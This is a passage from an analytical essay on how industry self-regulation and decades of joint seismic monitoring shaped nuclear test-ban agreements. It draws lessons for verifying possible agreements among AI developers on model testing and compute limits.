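The Environmental Protection Agency and the workplace safety agency OSHA could also punish chemical companies for breaking the law. The difference is that the nuclear institute could turn to the NRC when a member ignored it. King and Lenox, who cite Rees on this point, also note that the nuclear industry had fewer companies and that regulation limited competition between them. Comparing just two industries can't show which of these differences mattered most.

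King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need explicit penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company but have no stake in the result. The people who wanted to copy the nuclear institute for offshore drilling reached a similar view. William Reilly, co-chair of the oil spill commission, said that any new industry body would supplement strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010). The oil industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety in 2011 but placed it inside its main lobby group, against the commission's advice.

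Peer review led nuclear operators to accept somewhat more demanding commitments. The institute began accrediting plants' staff training programmes, and in 1985 the NRC chose to rely on this voluntary scheme instead of writing binding rules. A federal appeals court ruled in 1990 that Congress had required binding rules, and the NRC issued them in 1993. The voluntary scheme therefore helped delay a legal requirement, but it also gave operators a ready way to meet it.

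After the Fukushima disaster in Japan in March 2011, US operators made a larger commitment. They agreed to buy extra pumps and generators and to share two depots of emergency equipment, in Memphis and Phoenix. More than 30 years of joint work must have made this easier to organise. But another accident had also just alarmed the operators, and in March 2012 the NRC ordered them to prepare for the loss of their normal power and cooling, so they would have had to spend money anyway. The agreement also didn't require anyone to sell less electricity. When a reactor had to stop for safety reasons against its owner's wishes, the order came from the NRC.

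Responsible Care added a security code and certification, but its members never agreed on a common limit for pollution. According to Li and colleagues, the association recognised by 2002 that government regulation had caught up with the programme's requirements. Legislators and regulators had made much of the code compulsory for members and non-members alike.

Live Science's article on AI accidents compared AI developers with the nuclear industry at the time of Three Mile Island, when one company's failure turned the public against all of them. AI developers can also suffer for what a rival does or builds. Officials delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6, for example, because it was about as capable as a restricted Anthropic model. The comparison fits less well on competition, because most nuclear operators weren't rivals when they founded their institute.

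## Seismologists and the nuclear test ban

In 1996 the five recognised nuclear powers signed a treaty banning all nuclear test explosions, after experts from rival countries had worked together for 20 years on how to detect them. Signing the treaty was a sacrifice comparable to producing less, which neither the nuclear operators nor the chemical companies ever agreed among themselves to do. The test ban is the clearest case of long joint technical work followed by a hard agreement, although the parties were states and not companies.

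### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Nuclear tests in the air or the sea are easy to detect from their radioactive debris and sound waves. A deep underground test may produce nothing detectable from far away except seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. Seismologists who monitor a ban therefore have to tell explosions from earthquakes, and if the ban allows small tests, they also have to estimate an explosion's size.

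Seismologists first tried to tell explosions from earthquakes by which way the ground moved when the waves arrived. An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, so every distant station should record an upward movement first. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, so some stations should record a downward movement first. But background vibrations often hid the first movement.

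A better method of telling explosions from earthquakes emerged in the 1960s. It compares surface waves with body waves, which travel through the Earth's interior. When an earthquake and an explosion produce equally strong body waves, the earthquake's surface waves are much stronger. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes measurements from Nevada in which the earthquakes' surface waves were more than six times stronger on average.

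Estimating size is harder because rock varies from place to place. Seismologists measure an event's magnitude, m, and use it to calculate the explosion's yield, Y, in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT). Richards and Zavales give these formulas, which researchers worked out long after the first negotiations:

Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

Main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

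A 150-kiloton explosion at the Soviet site would have a magnitude of about 6.08. An analyst who put that magnitude into the Nevada formula would get about 470 kilotons. The Soviet Union could therefore have kept to a 150-kiloton limit and still appeared to be testing at about three times that limit.

### Experts agree in 1958 and fall out in 1959

On 1 July 1958 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva. Within eight weeks they agreed on a network of 160 to 170 land stations, which they thought could identify 90% of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. That left between 20 and 100 unexplained events a year for inspectors to investigate. The day after the conference ended, President Eisenhower proposed negotiations on a ban and offered to suspend American tests for a year. The experts' agreement made these offers easier, but the Soviet Union had already offered in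 March to stop testing if the West did too.

The experts had data from only one underground nuclear test. In January 1959 American negotiators said new tests in Nevada showed that the network would reach 90% only for events equivalent to about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, then told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. The true number turned out to be about zero. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation calculated that exploding a bomb in a huge cavern could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. Soviet delegates asked why a country that was serious about a ban would spend money on ways to evade it.

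When experts met again in late 1959, they couldn't agree on a joint statement, so the American, British and Soviet delegations each wrote their own. Soviet and American scientists disagreed along national lines about instruments, theories and data (Barth 1998, *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*). In 1960 the Soviet Union reported that 660 tons of ordinary explosive in Central Asia had produced waves as strong as those from a 5-kiloton test in Nevada. This was an early clue that explosions of different yields could produce the same magnitude in different places. Latter refused to accept the report without more details.

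By early 1963 Kennedy wanted 8 to 10 inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Khrushchev would allow 2 or 3. That summer they and the British settled for a partial ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, where each country could monitor the others from outside their borders.

The partial ban may have made a full one less likely, which is the danger described earlier of an easy agreement taking the place of a hard one. Johnson (2009), a former test-ban campaigner, argues in *Unfinished Business* that once testing went underground and out of sight, much of the pressure to end it disappeared. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty only on condition that the United States ran an extensive underground testing programme. Over the next three decades, governments carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

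### A network without a treaty

Richards and Zavales write that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests to the standard the United States had wanted in 1963. No full ban followed, but in 1974 the two superpowers agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate did not approve that limit until 1990.

After a meeting in 1973, the Swedish researchers Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson concluded that occasional gatherings of experts would lead to nothing concrete (Console, 2025, *The GSE Story*). In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts, with members from both blocs and from neutral countries. The conference renewed the group's mandate several times, and the experts met for four weeks a year until 1996. Dahlman, who chaired the group from 1983, writes in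 *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?* (2013) that governments did not see its work as a commitment to negotiate. They could therefore send experts without giving up any tests, much as AI companies can join a testing group without giving up any releases.

By 1978 the group had a basic design, with more than 50 stations, a system for exchanging data and international centres to process it. The group then ran three worldwide trials.

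| Trial | Participants | What the group tried |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Sending summary measurements to centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington |
| 1991 | Similar to 1984 | Sending full recordings as well, with a fourth centre in Canberra |
| 1995–2000 | 60 countries, with 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations | Sending continuous data to a single centre near Washington |

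The trials relied mostly on natural earthquakes, so countries could test the system without revealing anything about their weapons.

VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) credits the group with keeping the idea of a full ban alive when it had little political support. But the group's early work did not prevent the failure of the 1977–1980 American, British and Soviet talks on a full ban. The experts then spent more than a decade improving a monitoring network for a treaty that governments weren't negotiating.

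### Measuring each other's explosions

Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in March 1985 and stopped Soviet nuclear tests that August. President Reagan declined to do the same. In May 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed to set up seismic stations near both countries' test sites. American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan on 9 July, and their Soviet colleagues came to Nevada two years later. The project used ordinary explosives to measure how well the rock near the test sites carried seismic waves.

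Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), physicists who took part in these exchanges, write in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* that this openness had a dramatic effect in the US House of Representatives. In August 1986 the House voted to stop tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union did too. Winning enough Senate support for a law that halted American testing took another six years.

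Presidents Ford, Carter and Reagan all maintained that the United States couldn't be sure from a distance whether a Soviet test was within the 150-kiloton limit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. In December 1987 the two governments agreed to settle the dispute by measuring each other's explosions on site. In the Joint Verification Experiment, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan in September.

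The United States insisted on a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into the ground close to the bomb, and the shock wave crushes it from the bottom up. The faster the cable shortens, the larger the explosion. This method doesn't depend on waves that have crossed a continent, so scientists could use the yield it gave to check their estimates from distant seismic stations. In the Los Angeles Times article *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*, an American involved in the experiment said that his side had never seen Soviet yields before.

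In 1959 the Soviet side had refused to accept data from the American tests in Nevada, but now both sides had their own instruments at the same test hole. *Lab-to-Lab*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, reports that Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists. Whether the friendships or the measurements mattered more, the next agreement came quickly. In June 1990 the two presidents signed protocols that let each side measure the other's larger tests on site, and the 1974 treaty took effect that December.

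This is good evidence that joint work can lead to an agreement on verification. It is weaker evidence that joint work can produce a new limit, because the 150-kiloton limit was already 16 years old and both governments claimed to be observing it.

### Whether the end of the Cold War did the work

Johnson calls the 1996 treaty an unmistakable product of post-Cold War security concerns, but also gives campaigners much of the credit. Even the joint monitoring of 1986 owed a lot to politics. According to Physics Today (2013), Evgeny Velikhov, the physicist who arranged it on the Soviet side, belonged to Gorbachev's circle of advisers, who already wanted to end the nuclear arms race.

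| Years | Monitoring | Politics | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958–63 | Little data, and experts dispute it | Leaders favour a ban, and the Cuban missile crisis adds urgency | Partial ban |
| Late 1960s to 1976 | Good enough by the US standard of 1963 | Both superpowers want to keep testing | 150-kiloton limit, without US ratification |
| 1977–84 | Experts design and first try a global network | Talks fail and tension rises | No new agreement |
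| 1985–90 | Scientists measure on each other's territory | Gorbachev wants arms control | Protocols for the 150-kiloton limit |
| 1991–96 | The network becomes a working prototype | The Cold War is over | Full ban |

Monitoring kept improving, but agreements came only when the politics allowed them. If good monitoring had been enough, a full ban would have come by about 1970. Political change was therefore probably the main cause of the 1996 treaty.

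Joint work still gave negotiators a head start. Talks on the full ban began in January 1994 and ended in September 1996. The experts' 1978 design became the basis of the treaty's monitoring system, and the software from their third trial went to its data centre in Vienna. The group had taken eight years from its first meeting to its first worldwide trial, so at that pace a new group starting in 1994 would not have held such a trial until 2002. By then India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons, and the US Senate had rejected the treaty. Better computers would have sped up a new group, but it might still have missed the short period when the nuclear powers were willing to sign.

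The treaty also required less of those powers than a ban in 1963 would have. Russia, Britain and the United States had stopped testing by 1992, and France and China did their last tests in 1996, before signing. Downs and colleagues would probably call the treaty fairly shallow for these five, because it mostly confirmed what they were already doing. India, which wanted to keep the option of testing, refused to sign.

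Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named states with nuclear programmes or capabilities. Eight of them, including the United States, have not ratified it, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. Until the treaty takes effect, nobody can use its provisions for on-site inspections.

The monitoring network works even without a binding agreement. In 2006, when it was only 60% complete, about 20 of its stations detected North Korea's first nuclear test, which was fairly small. Von Hippel and colleagues report that North Korea is the only country to have broken the ban since 1998, although the Trump administrations have accused Russia and China of small tests. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 25 and Beyond* suggests that governments consider separating the network from the treaty so that the network can survive even if the treaty doesn't.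 Joint monitoring may therefore help maintain restraint without a binding agreement, although countries may also have refrained because they had little need to test.

### Why AI developers have a harder task

Joint measurement helps most when it measures what the agreement limits. The 1974 treaty limited explosive yield, which scientists jointly measured in 1988. The 1996 treaty bans explosions, and the Group of Scientific Experts had spent 20 years learning to detect them. Each improvement therefore weakened a particular argument against signing. Shared tests of AI models could likewise weaken arguments against a release norm that depends on the test results, but they don't measure the computing power used in training. For a compute limit, the closest equivalent of the 1988 experiment would be for two developers to each measure one of the other's training runs and compare the result with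 the owner's records.

Seismic waves also cross borders, so American stations could pick up Soviet tests even when Moscow allowed no foreign instruments in the country. An AI evaluator, however, can't examine an unreleased model unless its developer agrees.

The most successful test ban negotiations involved only a few governments, three in 1963 and two in 1990. The full ban, which needed 44 governments, stalled. An agreement among the leading American AI developers would also begin with a small group, but companies outside the group could take its members' customers.

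Governments that gave up nuclear tests lost no sales, and their existing weapons still worked. Weapons scientists did stand to lose work, and according to Johnson, those at the US laboratories deliberately publicised ways to hide tests in order to undermine Eisenhower's proposal. Eisenhower also had a committee of more independent scientists, who advised him that a ban was verifiable. AI developers stand to lose revenue from a limit, and they also employ many of the people best able to judge whether compliance could be verified.
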